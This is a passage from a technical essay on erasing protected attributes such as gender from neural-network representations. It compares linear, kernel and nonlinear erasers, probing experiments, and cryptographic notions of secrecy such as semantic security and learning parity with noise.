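The theorem depends on the assumption of fixed confidence. When δ is above one half, an observer of this kind incurs a loss of −log₂ δ on every correct guess and −log₂(1 − δ) on every wrong one, so its loss depends only on its accuracy. Its V-information is the gain in accuracy multiplied by log₂(δ/(1 − δ)). The theorem is therefore about accuracy, and LEACE doesn't provide the protection that the theorem assumes.

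The table of women and men is a counterexample for ordinary linear observers, who may choose any level of confidence. Their V-information about gender is zero, and LEACE would leave the numbers unchanged because the means are already equal. But the legitimate classifier predicts label A when the number is positive, and its answer carries 0.53 bits about gender. An observer who sees a positive answer can forecast "woman" with probability 0.9. An observer who sees the number can't make the same forecast with a linear score, because giving +1 a probability of 0.9 would force her to give +9 a probability of almost 1, and everyone at +9 is a man.

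Exact protection in terms of accuracy would be much stronger. For a balanced attribute, it requires every linear cut to leave the same share of both groups on each side. By the Cramér-Wold theorem, the two groups then have identical distributions, which is strict removal. But with a positive tolerance, the protection can fail if the later classifier has more than two labels.

### Classifiers with more labels

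In the earlier example of the four points (±1, ±1), where Z is the sign of the product, linear observers have no V-information about Z. A classifier trained to predict the quadrant can use the scores x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, −x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, one for each label. At each point, the correct quadrant's label has the highest score. At (1, 1), for example, the scores are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the classifier predicts the first label. An observer who receives the predicted label as four zero-or-one indicators can recover Z by putting positive weights on the two quadrants where Z is positive and negative weights on the other two. Her V-information has risen from 0 to 1 bit, although both she and the classifier used only linear scores.

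Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this construction to data that linear boundaries divide into regions, each containing only one value of the attribute. A classifier with enough labels can identify the region a data point falls in, and a linear observer can predict the attribute from the classifier's output.

A linear observer learns nothing about the attribute from the four scores alone, because they are linear functions of X'. The information becomes usable when the classifier picks the largest score, which is a nonlinear operation. The class V isn't closed under this step, because a linear function of the chosen label is a small neural network, which V doesn't contain. V-information can therefore increase, as it did with decryption in the example from Xu and colleagues. Almost every deployed classifier chooses among labels this way. Publishing the classifier's probabilities instead of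 its label doesn't avoid the problem, since a softmax is also nonlinear.

A small tolerance does not prevent this either. Suppose X' is a number between 0 and 1, and the interval is split into a hundred equal stripes that alternately contain only women and only men. A single cut predicts gender with at most 51% accuracy, and linear observers have about 0.0002 bits of V-information, so an auditor using either measure would probably pass this eraser. A linear yes-or-no classifier would be nearly harmless, because the shares of women and men who get a yes can differ by at most two percentage points. But a classifier with a hundred labels and linear scores can give each stripe its own label, so that each label identifies a gender.

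### Gender in biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues tested how much a later classifier leaks in practice, using short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They turned the biographies into vectors with BERT and reduced each vector to 256 numbers. They then erased gender with RLACE, which trains a projection against a linear adversary. Linear probes on the erased vectors were less than two percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common gender.

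For each of 15 pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, they then trained an ordinary linear classifier to tell the two apart, and a second linear classifier to predict gender from the first one's outputs. The outputs leaked little about gender, far less than linear observers could extract from the original vectors. When they instead trained both classifiers together to predict gender, without training the first to predict profession, more leaked, but still less than from the original vectors. Since the theorem allows almost no leak from well-guarded vectors, they conclude that RLACE's protection did not carry over perfectly to new biographies.

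The jointly trained classifiers did much better with more labels. In tests with 2 to 64 labels, 4 to 8 were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. A linear probe had failed to detect gender in the erased vectors, but a linear classifier followed by another linear classifier recovered it.

The labels in that experiment served only to encode gender. Someone who builds such a classifier intends to recover gender and needs biographies labelled with it, so they could instead train a neural network on the erased vectors. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an employer who trains a classifier for many professions in good faith. Ravfogel and colleagues report the leak from ordinary profession classifiers only for pairs of professions.

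*LEACE*, which also used BERT vectors of biographies, provides some evidence about ordinary classifiers with many labels. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between how often a profession classifier recognises women and men in the same profession. After the erasure, this gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. The gap does not measure leakage directly, because it compares women and men within a profession, and predictions that are independent of gender overall can still produce a gap. But the refitted classifier evidently treated women and men differently in ways that the old one had not.

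The demographic parity gaps described earlier, which Saillenfest measured after nonlinear erasure, are more direct evidence because nobody trained the occupation classifier to reveal gender.

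## Why a guarantee does not carry over to stronger observers

A guarantee against one class of observers also covers any subset of that class, but it implies nothing about observers outside the class unless the data meet further conditions. For example, a guarantee against linear observers can fail against an observer that takes the largest of several linear scores.

### Larger, smaller and overlapping classes

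Suppose every observer in V is also in a larger class U, and both classes can forecast the attribute's base rate. Without the vector, the lowest expected loss is then H(Z) in both. With the vector, the best observer in U does at least as well as the best in V, because U contains all of V's forecasts and more. Xu and colleagues call this monotonicity. It follows that

I_V(X'→Z) ≤ I_U(X'→Z) ≤ I(X';Z)

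If I_U is below ε, so is I_V, but when I_V is zero, I_U can be anything from zero to H(Z). The first claim requires the condition about the base rate. The earlier observers who could forecast only 0.9 or 0.1 did not meet it, and they had more V-information about a coin than an observer without limits.

Two classes of observers can also overlap without either containing the other, and then a guarantee against one does not carry over to the other. Neighbour observers, for example, forecast a weighted average of the attributes of known records, giving more weight to nearer ones. In the earlier example of a hundred stripes that alternately contain only women and only men, linear observers learn almost nothing, but a neighbour observer with 10,000 known records has about a hundred in each stripe and is nearly always right.

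The reverse can happen with long vectors. Suppose each record is a vector of 768 independent, normally distributed coordinates with variance 1, and the means of two equally common groups differ by 2 in the first coordinate only. A linear rule identifies the group 84% of the time. But the squared distance between two records averages 1,536 within a group and 1,540 between groups, with a standard deviation of about 78, so a record's neighbours are only slightly more likely to come from its own group than from the other.

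An eraser that stops both kinds of observer may still fail against someone who combines their methods. For example, with the four points (±1, ±1), an observer who reads only one coordinate cannot recover the product, but two such observers can recover it by sharing what they read.

A guarantee against a larger class of observers also covers any smaller class within it, but training rarely delivers such a guarantee. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection that brings the two groups' distributions together, as measured by the distance between their mean feature vectors under a Gaussian kernel. If that distance were zero, the groups' ordinary means would also be equal, but if it is only small, those means can still differ and a linear probe may recover the attribute. They therefore offer a version that first applies a form of LEACE, then learns the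 projection on the remaining dimensions.

### Parity

The gap between two classes can be as large as the attribute's entropy. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let Z be the product of all n. This is the four-point example when n = 2.

An observer who reads any n − 1 of the coordinates learns nothing about Z, because Z is the product of all n signs and the missing sign is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The coordinates she has read have zero mutual information with Z, so more computing power would not help her, but she would know Z if she read the last coordinate.

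Suppose the observer can now read all n coordinates, but her score must be a polynomial of degree at most n − 1. The square of each sign is 1, so the polynomial reduces to a constant plus a weighted sum of products, each of which omits at least one coordinate. Each product has mean 0 in both groups, so the score has the same mean in both. By the argument used earlier for linear observers, no such score has lower log loss than a constant forecast, so the V-information is zero. With n = 20, these polynomials have 1,048,575 adjustable weights. Adding one term, the product of all twenty signs, raises the V-information from 0 to 1 bit.

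The polynomial observers fail only on log loss. With n = 20, some polynomial of degree 19 has the correct sign at all but one of the 1,048,576 points. It equals Z minus a function that is zero everywhere except at one point, scaled so that the degree-20 term cancels. Its score is 1 in the right direction at every other point and 1,048,575 in the wrong direction at that one. This single mistake adds enough log loss to cancel all the gains, although the accuracy is almost perfect. The observer who is missing one coordinate, in contrast, has an accuracy of exactly 50%.

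### An early attack experiment

In 2020, Xu and colleagues tested whether protection transfers between three classes of observers. Class A contained neighbour observers that could adjust only how fast the weights change with distance. Class B contained two-layer neural networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Class C contained three-layer networks with a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead.

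They used three datasets common in fairness research. The attribute was gender in the UCI Adult data, age in the German credit data, and one of 18 combinations of age and gender in the Heritage Health data. For each class, they trained a representation to minimise the V-information available to that class. They then attacked every representation with every class, giving a three-by-three table of AUCs for each dataset, with the attackers in the rows.

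The lowest AUC in each row was usually on the diagonal, which means that an attacker usually learned less from the representation trained against its own class than from those trained against the other two. In a plot of one representation trained against neighbour observers, the groups appeared more evenly spread, but a two-layer network still achieved an AUC of 0.857 on that representation.

Class C contains class B if C's layers are wide enough, because two leaky units together can reproduce an ordinary ReLU. An exact guarantee against C would then also hold against B. So if the representation trained against C leaked anything to B, the training had not achieved a guarantee against C. The experiment therefore mixes failures caused by differences between the classes with failures caused by imperfect training.

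These were small networks on small tables of data, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Later erasers target much larger classes.

### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

Giving a linear eraser more features can strengthen it. For example, the kernel (x·y + 1)² on two coordinates corresponds to six features, apart from scaling: a constant, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. A linear observer of these features is a quadratic observer of x. If an eraser gives the groups equal mean feature vectors, the theorem of Belrose and colleagues guarantees that no linear observer of the features learns anything about the attribute.

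Akbari and colleagues point out that an eraser applied in a feature space stops only linear observers of that space. For example, suppose Z is the parity of three signs, X₁X₂X₃. Apart from constants, the quadratic features are the three signs and their pairwise products. All six have mean 0 in both groups, so the eraser has nothing to remove. But an observer can still recover Z by multiplying the feature X₁ by the feature X₂X₃.

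A Gaussian kernel doesn't solve this problem, even though it is characteristic. The eraser deletes a direction from φ(X), and the remaining vector is generally not φ(x') for any x', so equal means of these remaining vectors don't imply independence.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tested this kind of eraser on GloVe word vectors, labelled by whether the word leans male or female. The eraser deleted one direction from the feature vectors while an adversary tried to predict gender from what was left. To make this affordable, they approximated each feature vector by 1,024 numbers. They then trained a network to produce ordinary word vectors whose features matched the erased ones. Before the erasure, attackers with every kernel predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. Afterwards, the results depended on the attacker:

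| Kernel used for erasure | Attacker with the same kernel | Polynomial attacker | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| Equal mix of all kernels | 49% | 98% | 97% |

In the first row, the polynomial attacker used different kernel settings from the eraser. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that a different kernel, or the same kernel with different settings, defines different features. A quadratic kernel may not even include the linear features. In two dimensions, for example, the kernel (x·y)² has only x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. The mixture of kernels was no better than the others at stopping a neural network.

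Approximate erasure probably explains some of these failures. Two polynomial kernels of the same degree have the same features up to scaling if both include a positive constant, so an exact guarantee would transfer between them. But the erasure was not exact, since attackers with the same kernel still reached up to 75%.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues designed Obliviator to hide the attribute from an observer who applies a new feature map to the erased vector. It trains a neural network to output an X' whose dependence on Z, measured by HSIC, is as small as possible. The process runs in rounds. Let Xᵢ be the input to round i and X the original vector. The network minimises

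HSIC(X',Z) − a·HSIC(X',X) − b·HSIC(X',Xᵢ) − c·HSIC(X',Y)

where a, b and c are weights. The three subtracted terms reward the network for keeping useful information, and the last applies only if labels for the task are available. Between rounds, Obliviator looks for smooth functions of X' that vary with X, Xᵢ and Y but have no covariance with the attribute. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

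Training in rounds matters. When Akbari and colleagues instead trained a network with one or four hidden layers in a single step, the attacker's accuracy fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated above chance.

Leakage was measured as the highest accuracy that any of ten attacks reached on each erased representation. Three attacks used a neural network with two hidden layers. The other seven used a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which is a linear classifier in that kernel's feature space. The test data were biographies labelled with gender and two sets of tweets labelled with race. When the vectors came from a BERT model fine-tuned for the task, the best earlier erasure method left accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. With unmodified BERT and no task labels, the gap was 8 to 12 points. Obliviator reduced accuracy to about chance in both settings.

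Testing with only one kind of attacker could have given a misleading result. After the single-step erasure with four hidden layers, the neural networks scored at chance while a support vector machine reached about 80%. When Akbari and colleagues used their second step to reduce the vectors' dimensions, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine. They conclude that the attribute was still there and that the networks had failed because they were hard to train.

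Against Obliviator, random forests and a deeper network with five hidden layers recovered no more of the attribute than the original attackers did. Late in the erasure, the deeper network could barely beat chance even on its training records. This suggests that the groups' vectors really overlapped, since a flexible network can usually memorise its training records when their vectors are far enough apart.

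Obliviator's guarantee doesn't cover all observers. The program estimates HSIC from a sample and replaces the kernel's infinitely many features with a few thousand random ones. Two different distributions can have equal means on any finite list of features, so even if HSIC computed with those features were exactly zero, some observers could still recover information about the attribute.

### The cost of stronger protection

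The cost in task accuracy depends on how closely the attribute and the task are related. Akbari and colleagues measured this with vectors from DeepMoji, a model that reads the emotion in tweets. The task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the attribute was race, inferred from dialect. They varied the share of happy tweets in African-American English, and gave sad tweets the opposite mix. The table shows the accuracy on the task before erasure and when Obliviator had reduced the attackers' accuracy on race to 65% and 55%:

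| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Before | Race at 65% | Race at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

When race and sentiment were unrelated, protection lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one percentage point. At the most skewed setting, it lowered it by almost fifteen points, about six of which were lost in reducing the attackers' accuracy from 65% to 55%. The earlier bound for tasks that correlate with the attribute implies that some loss is unavoidable in the skewed data. Akbari and colleagues add that a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of how strongly the vectors and the attribute depend on each other in the wider population.

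The last few percentage points of leakage took the most computation. For BERT vectors of biographies, erasing gender without task labels took 483 seconds. About two thirds of that time was spent lowering the attackers' accuracy from 60% to 53.7%, which is chance.

Part of the lost accuracy comes from the method. Simai and colleagues report that their autoencoder, even without profession labels, predicts professions better than Obliviator at the same level of gender leakage. They argue that raising the HSIC between X' and X favours structure that suits the kernel, which may not preserve the most information. Akbari and colleagues found that the trade-off also depends on the language model. Using DeepSeek vectors and profession labels, they removed gender almost completely with only a mild loss of accuracy.

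### When a guarantee extends upward

A guarantee against V extends to all observers if V contains the best possible forecast, p(z|x'). No larger class can then do better, so the V-information equals the mutual information, and the guarantee holds at the same tolerance for every observer.

Linear observers have the best forecast when the groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ. For two groups with means m₀ and m₁, where a share p of people have Z = 1, the log odds are

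ln [p(1|x)/p(0|x)] = ln [p/(1 − p)] + (m₁ − m₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − (m₀ + m₁)/2)

If the classes have normal distributions with equal covariances, the quadratic terms cancel and the score is linear. If the means are equal too, the distributions are identical. LEACE equalizes the means with a linear map, which keeps the distributions normal, so it achieves strict removal in this case, apart from sampling error. If the covariances differ, a quadratic term remains, and a guarantee against quadratic observers covers all observers. Akbari and colleagues similarly argue that erasers working in a kernel's feature space would ensure independence only if the features were roughly Gaussian.

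Random noise makes a weaker assumption sufficient. Suppose an eraser produces vectors of length at most r whose moments up to order N are the same in both groups. Order 1 covers the means, order 2 adds the covariances, and so on. The eraser then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. One can expand the difference between the two noisy distributions as a series in which the difference between the groups' moments of order m is divided by σᵐ√(m!). The terms up to order N vanish, and bounding the rest gives

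T ≤ √( Σ_{m>N} (r/σ)^{2m} / m! )

where T is again the total variation distance between the groups, which limits accuracy on a balanced attribute to 1/2 + T/2. The noise also limits the accuracy on every other balanced yes-or-no label, because no two vectors are more than 2r apart. The table shows the upper limits:

| Noise σ | Any balanced label | Attribute, equal means | Attribute, equal means and covariances | Attribute, equal moments up to order 3 |
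|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 84% | 84% | 73% | 61% |
| 2r | 69% | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| 10r | 54% | 50.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

If the noise has σ = 2r and the attribute's classes have equal means and covariances, no observer can predict the attribute with more than 53% accuracy, while accuracy on a task could in principle still reach 69%. Fine details such as the parity of many coordinates appear only in high-order moments, which noise suppresses most.

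Limiting how sharply the observer's score can change has a similar effect. If the score is w·φ(x), where φ is the feature vector of a Gaussian kernel, a longer w allows sharper changes. For a balanced attribute, the average scores of the two groups can differ by at most the length of w times √(8·HSIC), so a small HSIC protects against every observer whose w is short. In the four-point example with the kernel used earlier, a score that averages +1 in one group and −1 in the other needs a w of length at least 3.2. Multiplying all the coordinates by 0.1 raises this lower bound to 201, but a neural network with no limit on its weights can undo the scaling by multiplying them by 10.

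### Whether neural representations meet these conditions

Most evidence from real vectors suggests that the groups are not normally distributed with equal covariances. If they were, a neural network could not outperform the best linear probe. But after the linear erasure of sex from the chest X-ray vectors described earlier, a small network did far better than a linear probe. Avitan and colleagues' results for language models suggest that differences in covariance are a large part of the problem, though perhaps not all of it.

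Saillenfest and Lemberger rely on another assumption, that all the information about the attribute lies in some subspace of the representation. If the remaining coordinates are independent of the attribute, deleting that subspace protects against every observer, however complicated the patterns it contained. But the subspace may be large and may contain information that a task needs. Their method lets the user choose how many dimensions to keep, and they say no single choice is best for all purposes.

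Smoothness is also doubtful for language models. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length has only finitely many possible hidden states, so their distribution is discrete, even if it looks smooth in a sample.

An engineer can impose smoothness by adding noise, but the limits in the table then hold only if the moments are exactly equal. A vector of 768 numbers has 295,296 distinct variances and covariances and about 76 million third-order moments, far too many to estimate accurately from 10,000 records. The noise may also reduce accuracy on a real task much more than the table suggests, because the 69% for σ = 2r is based on two labels at opposite ends of the space. In a representation that encodes many things at once, any one label usually accounts for only a small part of a vector's length.

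## Observers limited by computing time or data

The observer classes considered so far restrict the form of the prediction function, so an observer can escape the restriction by using a function of another form. Cryptographers restrict running time instead. Under their definitions, a message can be secret even if its encrypted form fully determines it, as long as nobody without the key can learn anything about the message in a feasible time.

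### Perfect secrecy and the one-time pad

The mathematician Claude Shannon defined secrecy against unlimited observers in a classified 1945 report, published in 1949. Let M be a message and C its encrypted form, the ciphertext. A cipher has perfect secrecy if I(C;M) = 0, which is strict removal with the whole message as the attribute.

The one-time pad is a cipher with zero mutual information between the message and the ciphertext. The sender writes the message in bits, tosses a fair coin for each bit to make the key, and flips every message bit where the key has a 1. The message 1011 with the key 0110 becomes 1101, and the receiver flips the same bits back to recover the message. Each of the 16 possible four-bit messages would produce 1101 under exactly one of the 16 equally likely keys, so an eavesdropper who sees 1101 learns nothing about which message was sent. The earlier example of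 four points (±1, ±1) is a one-time pad for a single bit, in which X₁ is the encryption of Z and X₂ is the key.

The key must be at least as uncertain as the message:

H(M) = H(M|C) ≤ H(M,K|C) = H(K|C) + H(M|C,K) = H(K|C) ≤ H(K)

The first equality is perfect secrecy. The term H(M|C,K) is zero because the receiver can recover the message from the ciphertext and the key. History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* states that Shannon proved every unbreakable cipher must meet the requirements of the one-time pad. The sender also can't reuse a key, because comparing two ciphertexts made with it shows exactly where the messages differ. Encrypting a vector of 768 numbers, at 32 bits each, therefore takes 24,576 fresh key bits, and a million such vectors need about 3 gigabytes of key.

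### Semantic security

Goldwasser and Micali (1984) showed in *Probabilistic Encryption* how a short key can protect a message from an observer with limited computing time. They compare two guessing games. In the first, the observer guesses f(m), some property of a random message m, without seeing anything. In the second, she knows the encryption method, chooses the property herself, and sees an encryption of m before she guesses. A cipher is semantically secure if no polynomial-time observer has more than a negligible advantage in the second game over the first. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length k. An advantage is negligible if, as k grows, it eventually falls below every inverse power of k (1/k, 1/k² and so on).

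This is the accuracy version of guardedness applied to every property of the message at once, including properties that no computer could work out from the original message.

Their own cipher encrypts one bit at a time. The receiver picks two large primes and publishes their product n. To send a 0, the sender picks a random number x that shares no factor with n and sends the remainder of x² after division by n. To send a 1, the sender first multiplies x² by a published number y, chosen so that the result never leaves the same remainder as a square. With n = 21 and y = 5, a 0 becomes 1, 4 or 16, and a 1 becomes 5, 17 or 20. Someone who knows that 21 is 3 × 7 can divide the encrypted number by 3, which leaves a remainder of 1 if the bit was 0 and 2 if it was 1.

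The two lists have no number in common, so the ciphertext determines the bit, and for a fair bit the mutual information is 1 bit. But if n has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a fast way to tell the lists apart without the prime factors of n. Goldwasser and Micali assume that there is none and prove that their cipher is then secure for messages of any practical length. If an observer could tell encryptions of two l-bit messages apart with advantage ε, she could also tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 with advantage at least ε/l, which contradicts the assumption. This is because changing one message into the other one bit at a time takes at most l steps, so her answers must shift by at least ε/l at some step.

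Semantic security also avoids the earlier problem with V-information, that the class of all fast programs includes one with the decryption key built in. In semantic security, the program is fixed before the receiver draws the key at random, so a program with one key built in succeeds for only a negligible share of keys.

### Later processing

Suppose a company trains a classifier on ciphertexts and publishes its answers, and an observer tries to learn something from them. If the classifier takes n² steps on an input of length n, its output has length at most n². If the observer's program takes the cube of its input length, the two together take at most about n⁶ steps. The combination is therefore also a polynomial-time program, which the definition already covers. But a linear observer of the label that a linear classifier chooses isn't a linear observer of the original vector, which is why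 linear guardedness failed there.

An efficient program can also serve as an attack even if nobody intended it as one. Finzi and colleagues give an example involving pseudorandom generators, fast programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time program can tell from coin tosses. If the sorting program quicksort, which uses random numbers, ran noticeably slower with pseudorandom numbers, timing it would distinguish them from coin tosses. It must therefore run almost as fast with them as with truly random ones.

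Training a probe is also a computation, so the limit on the observer's computing time applies to it. When the encryption method is public, an observer can make as many labelled ciphertexts as she has time for. Semantic security then implies that no probe she trains on them will noticeably beat guessing.

Protection this strong lowers accuracy as much as strict removal does on any task that an efficient classifier performs without the key. In the earlier example, where the label is A for 90% of women and 10% of men, a classifier's answer is also a guess at gender. If no efficient observer of X' can guess gender with an advantage above ε, an efficient classifier's accuracy on the label is at most 60% plus ε. The eraser that had to stop only linear observers allowed 100% accuracy.

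### What the guarantee requires

The security of such ciphers depends on unproved assumptions. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only the key holder can decrypt, relies on the assumption that some operations are easier to do than to undo.

Public-key encryption also needs a secret key and fresh randomness. If a public method always gave the same ciphertext for the same message, an observer could encrypt "yes" and "no" herself and see which result matched the ciphertext she had observed. Goldwasser and Micali add that a fixed encryption function always reveals some property of the message, such as whether its ciphertext is an even number.

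A learned eraser normally has no key or randomness. It applies one fixed function to every record and is trained to defeat certain observers while keeping useful features. This training does not guarantee that recovering the attribute is as hard as a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard, so when one probe fails, a better one may succeed.

An engineer could store an encrypted copy of each person's gender next to a vector that is independent of gender. The whole record would then carry all the information about gender, but only the key holder could use it.

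### Learning parity with noise

Cryptographers also believe that some attributes are infeasible to learn from examples even when a very short program can predict them. Their standard example is learning parity with noise (LPN), which *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states in a form that fits a representation X and an attribute Z. X is n random bits, and a secret list s selects some of them, typically about half. Z is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise, but noise flips it with probability η.

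Let n be 1,000 and η be 0.1. Someone who knows s can predict Z with 90% accuracy, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. An observer who doesn't know s has only labelled records. Without noise, each record would be an equation about s, and she could solve for s with a little over 1,000 of them by adding equations to eliminate unknowns. With noise, the sums become less reliable as she adds more equations. A sum of 20 is right only 50.6% of the time, and elimination needs sums of hundreds. She could instead pick 1,000 records and hope that none is wrong, but that happens about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts.

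Better methods exist, but no known method is fast. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best known algorithms take time exponential in ηn, or in n/log n if the observer has an enormous number of records. It also notes that finding s and distinguishing the records from ones labelled by coin tosses are equally hard. So if LPN is hard, an auditor has no feasible test that would even detect the leak. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) adds that no efficient learner can then use such records to build a classifier noticeably better than chance.

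The earlier example with a trillion random labels was hard because 10,000 records contained no evidence of the dependence. Here, a few thousand records are enough in principle to single out s, and the observer lacks only the time to find it. The V-information is still 0.53 bits if V contains all parity functions.

The difficulty of recovering Z depends on how many coordinates the parity involves. If Z were the parity of only three coordinates out of 768, an observer could test all 75 million possible triples on a computer. An eraser would probably not produce a parity of hundreds of coordinates unless someone designed it to.

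LPN also has less theoretical support than some other assumptions in cryptography. For a related problem, learning with errors, a method that solves typical cases would also solve the hardest cases of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Earlier results of this kind for LPN applied only when the noise was close to one half. Aggarwal and colleagues extend them to much lower noise, but must assume that two decoding problems are hard at the same time. They say nobody has studied this combination on its own.

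### Charging for the effort of learning

Description-length probing measures how much an observer must learn to predict the attribute. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice knows the attributes, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both already had a good probe, the number of bits she needed would be the probe's total log loss. Since Bob doesn't have the probe, she must also use bits to convey it.

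Voita and Titov use two codes. The variational code sends the probe's weights directly, at a precision that depends on how much each weight matters. Its length is

KL(β‖α) + expected log loss

where α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, β is the distribution that Alice fits to the data, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first small block of t₁ attributes as if all K values were equally likely. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next, larger block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the end. The length is

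t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of attributes | their vectors)

where pᵢ is the probe after i rounds of training. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes these two as the standard ways to compute code lengths for neural networks.

Voita and Titov tested the codes on word vectors from the language model ELMo. One task was to predict each word's part of speech. In a control task, every distinct word had a randomly chosen tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. These are the results for ELMo's lowest layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence:

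| | Part of speech | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Variational code | 163,000 bits | 267,000 bits |
| Online code | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |

The probe was more accurate on the random tags than on parts of speech, but the random tags took far more bits to describe. The variational method also removes neurons that a probe doesn't need, leaving 33 and 49 in the two hidden layers for parts of speech, and 214 and 137 for the random tags. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the code for parts of speech was shorter in all ten.

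In these terms, removal would mean that, with n labelled records and a given kind of probe, the vectors don't noticeably shorten the description of the attributes below n·H(Z) bits. Whether this is true depends on n. Suppose erased vectors leak 0.01 bits per record to a linear probe with 768 weights. By a standard approximation, learning d weights from n records adds (d/2) log₂ n bits to the description. With 10,000 records, the probe shortens the description by 100 bits, but learning it adds about 5,100, so the attribute counts as removed. With a million records, the probe shortens the description by 10,000 bits and learning it adds about 7,700, so the attribute no longer counts as removed.

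Even when an attribute has a long code, an observer with more data or computing time may still be able to predict it. The random tags took many bits to learn, but someone with ELMo's vectors and 950,000 labelled words could predict them correctly 96% of the time.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues put a limit on running time as well as a price on learning. In the version that suits attributes, X' and Z stand for a whole dataset. Among all programs that run within T steps and forecast Z from X', let P* be the one that minimises

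|P| + E[−log₂ P(Z|X')]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of P* is the epiplexity, S_T(Z|X'), which measures the structure that an observer with this much time can learn. The expected log loss of P* is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(Z|X'), which measures what still looks random to her.

The output of a pseudorandom generator can look much more random than it is. If a generator stretches a seed of k bits to n bits, the output has an entropy of only k bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers, its time-bounded entropy is almost n and its epiplexity is almost constant. To such an observer, a million bits generated from a 256-bit seed look like a million coin tosses and offer nothing to learn.

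Finzi and colleagues illustrate both quantities with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that all update at once according to a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models on 100 million tokens of data to predict the final row from the first. The first row determines the last, so the ordinary conditional entropy is zero for every rule. With rule 15, the models soon predicted the result perfectly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. With rule 30, the models made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was highest and there was almost no epiplexity. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high.

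Low epiplexity alone therefore doesn't show that an attribute is gone, since it was low both for the rule the models learned at once and for the one they couldn't learn. A claim of removal would have to state that H_T(Z|X') is close to n·H(Z), meaning that any program within the time limit predicts the attributes about as well without the erased vectors as with them. Because the definition counts the program's length, it can also miss a leak so small that using it adds more bits to the program than it saves in encoding the dataset's attributes.

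Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate these quantities by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate of epiplexity is the area under the training loss curve above its final level. If a network makes no progress, some other program still might, just as another probe might succeed where one has failed. With rule 30, a network could predict the outcome of 8 steps as well as is theoretically possible, but the models had learned nothing about the outcome of 48 steps.

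### Limits that change over time

Finzi and colleagues expect time-bounded entropy to fall, in general, as the budget T grows. Faster hardware lets an observer do more in a given time, and a better algorithm often helps much more. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, in about 60 hours. The attack lowered the expected number of operations needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The scheme was not yet in use, and its larger versions remain impractical to break.

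AI Frontiers describes two similar setbacks. In 2022, researchers used an hour of computing on an ordinary PC to break SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers that had passed earlier rounds of a US government evaluation. In August 2026, an attack appeared on McEliece, a nearly fifty-year-old scheme that, like LPN, relies on the difficulty of correcting errors in a code. Preliminary estimates put the computation needed for the attack below the government's security threshold.

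*AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes an AI-found quantum attack on the lattice-based standards that now protect much web traffic. The attack would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, too many to be practical, and three accompanying papers support the security of such systems. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports no public record, as of December 5, of anyone breaking encryption that is in use.

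Cryptographers can respond to a better attack by lengthening the key, though this doesn't protect ciphertexts that someone has already copied. Martin notes that some of today's encrypted data could still do harm if someone decrypted it in ten years. Erased vectors carry the same risk once a company has released them, and a learned eraser has no key to lengthen. The recipient may also acquire more labelled records. In the linear probe example, increasing the number of records from 10,000 to a million made the attribute worth learning, with no change to the vectors or the probe.

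## Observers who know something else

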